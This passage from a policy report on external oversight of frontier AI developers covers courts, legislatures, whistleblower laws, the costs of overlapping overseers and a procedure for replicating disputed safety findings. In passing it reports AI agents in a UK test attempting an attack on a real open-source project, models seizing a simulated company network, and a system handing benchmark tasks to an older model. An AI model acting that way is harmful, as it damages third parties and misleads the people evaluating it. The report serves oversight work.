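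Neither company risked much, because the models were already on sale and OpenAI had launched GPT-5 before the reports came out, so Anthropic was criticising older products. The two also exchanged results before publication. This helps to catch errors, but it could also let rivals who hold damaging results about each other agree to soften their reports. Bowman and colleagues expected such exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because they take a lot of organising and require expertise in unfamiliar models.

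### Courts and legislatures

In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". No court has yet tested that claim. But a lawsuit can produce evidence that an evaluator could not get by asking, as when Mira Murati testified under oath about a skipped safety review. Judges don't need a developer's goodwill, but they can't act until somebody sues, which is often after the harm has happened.

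Legislatures can ask questions sooner. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covers a letter in which AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged to the chair of a House of Commons committee that AISI had lost access to Mythos 5.1. Congressional committees can also subpoena documents. Democrats will control them from January 2027 and will have a political motive to examine how the Trump administration treated developers. That makes the committees useful for exposing favouritism by this administration, but they may look less closely at a Democratic president.

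### What protects employees who speak up

Employees may know about a fault that no outsider has found. Their legal protection depends on where they work and whom they tell.

California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the state's frontier AI law. These employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway (FindLaw, 2026).

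The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* also lists an exclusion for lawful federal government activity. Shane Jones, the Microsoft engineer who complained about violent images, probably would not have met either the job requirement or the risk threshold.

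SB 53 does not cover the staff of a cloud partner or government contractor unless their employer is a frontier developer. Even then, it appears to protect only reports about the employer's own activities, so a Google employee could report a danger from Gemini but might not be protected for reporting one from Anthropic's Claude. California's older whistleblower law, *CA Labor Code § 1102.5* (Justia, 2024), applies to employers generally, including cloud partners and private contractors. It protects reports of legal violations, so it offers little help to someone reporting a dangerous model that breaks no law.

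The EU's whistleblowing directive is much broader. The text on EUR-Lex (2024) covers civil servants, the self-employed, shareholders, and staff of contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. People who work for government contractors, or for a cloud company that supplies a developer, therefore qualify. Since 2 August 2026 the directive has explicitly covered breaches of the AI Act. Koivula and Koch, who wrote a guide to the rules, note that it excludes some defence and security procurement, and that it may not cover risks from models a developer uses only internally. The employment relationship must also fall under EU law, so an engineer in Seattle on an American contract would usually have no protection.

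An employee in the EU can go public if the authorities fail to act in time, if the danger is imminent, or if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that the authorities are colluding with the company. The last condition is especially relevant when a company has captured its overseer, though member states have implemented the right to go public differently. The EU's AI Office also runs an anonymous reporting channel for employees, contractors, shareholders and managers, according to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026).

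The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, proposed in the US Congress in 2025, would protect current and former employees and independent contractors of almost any private employer, including cloud partners and government contractors. They could tell a regulator, Congress or a manager about a breach of federal law or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay, and an employer could not use a contract to remove these rights. The bill would not protect someone who went to the press.

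Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but point out that it might not stop a developer from retaliating against an outside evaluator's employees, because the developer does not employ them. They propose covering anyone who sees a non-public model under a written agreement. They also note that a federal law already protects employees of government contractors who report wrongdoing. Like the bills on testing and auditing, this one will lapse if the current Congress does not pass it.

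| Law | Developer's staff | Cloud partner's staff | Government contractor's staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Only those responsible for critical safety risks | Only if the partner is a frontier developer | Only if the contractor is a frontier developer |
| EU directive | Yes | Yes | Yes, with an exclusion for some defence and security work |
| Proposed US act | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### The costs of overlap

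More overseers will raise more false alarms, and rivals may exaggerate real faults. If each of three independent overseers has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly reporting a serious fault in a sound model, the chance of at least one false report is about 14 per cent. A government that dislikes the developer could act on whichever report suits it. Amazon's warning about Fable 5 illustrates the difficulty, because Amazon both invested in Anthropic and competed with it.

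Each additional tester could also leak secrets, and testing can itself cause harm. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access in the tests that led to the attempted attack on the open-source project. The project's maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no real-world damage. AISI then searched about 40,000 older test transcripts for similar behaviour and began adding real-time monitoring, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Anthropic paused some outside cyber tests, so one tester's accident can cause other testers to lose access.

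Some checks avoid this problem because they need no access. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, examined how far outsiders could verify Anthropic's published report on the two models and compared it with reports from OpenAI and Google. Simula did not test the models, so its analysis could identify missing evidence but not hidden faults.

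Overseers may also do less if each assumes that another is checking. Suppose this lowers each overseer's chance of reporting a fault in the first example from 40 to 15 per cent. All three would then stay silent 61 per cent of the time, slightly worse than the 60 per cent for a single overseer with a 40 per cent chance of reporting. A public list of who is testing each model, and for which dangers, would make it harder for overseers to rely on a check that nobody is doing.

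National institutes could also burden developers with overlapping tests and conflicting standards, as CEPA warns. If the institutes agreed on how to measure a fault, they would reduce that burden without putting one institute in charge of every finding.

### Settling a disputed finding

Suppose AISI reports a serious bypass in a new model and the developer calls it minor. They could settle the dispute in four steps.

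1. AISI, the developer and any other overseer with access score the bypass on a common severity scale. They submit their scores before seeing anyone else's, so that the scores stay independent.
2. A neutral team, chosen by neither AISI nor the developer, repeats the test on the same version of the model. It tries the same attack on comparable models and grades the answers without knowing which model wrote them.
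3. The developer replies in writing within, say, ten working days. It can correct errors and offer a fix, but it cannot veto publication.
4. AISI publishes the finding, the scores, the neutral team's result and the reply, along with everyone's ties to the developer. It leaves out details that would help an attacker and states what it has omitted.

The neutral team would need to try each bypass enough times to detect one that works only occasionally. If a bypass works one time in five, a team that tries it ten times has an 11 per cent chance of missing it, while twenty attempts reduce that to about 1 per cent. The team would also have to agree in advance on what counts as the model's answer, because a system may pass some tasks to another model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5, the system passed about 8 per cent of tasks to an older model,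 Claude Opus 4.8. Another tester, Vals AI, published separate scores with and without the older model's answers.

Replication would filter out most false alarms, but also some reports of real faults. If the neutral team wrongly confirmed one false report in ten, the chance of a false alarm would fall from 14 per cent to about 1.4 per cent. If it also failed to confirm one real fault in ten, the chance of a confirmed report of a real fault would fall from 78 to 71 per cent. AISI should therefore publish findings that the team could not reproduce, marked as unconfirmed.

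AISI's December 2026 report on a simulated company network is a good example for the published record to follow. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in every completed run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI said it had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were present, and a mistake in its own router settings had given the models an easier start than it intended. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI also plans to run the test on other companies' models, which will help readers judge whether the weakness is particular to OpenAI.

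The neutral team would still need access, and a developer or its government could refuse it. The published record should then name who refused and give their reason, so that readers don't mistake a blocked test for a failed one.
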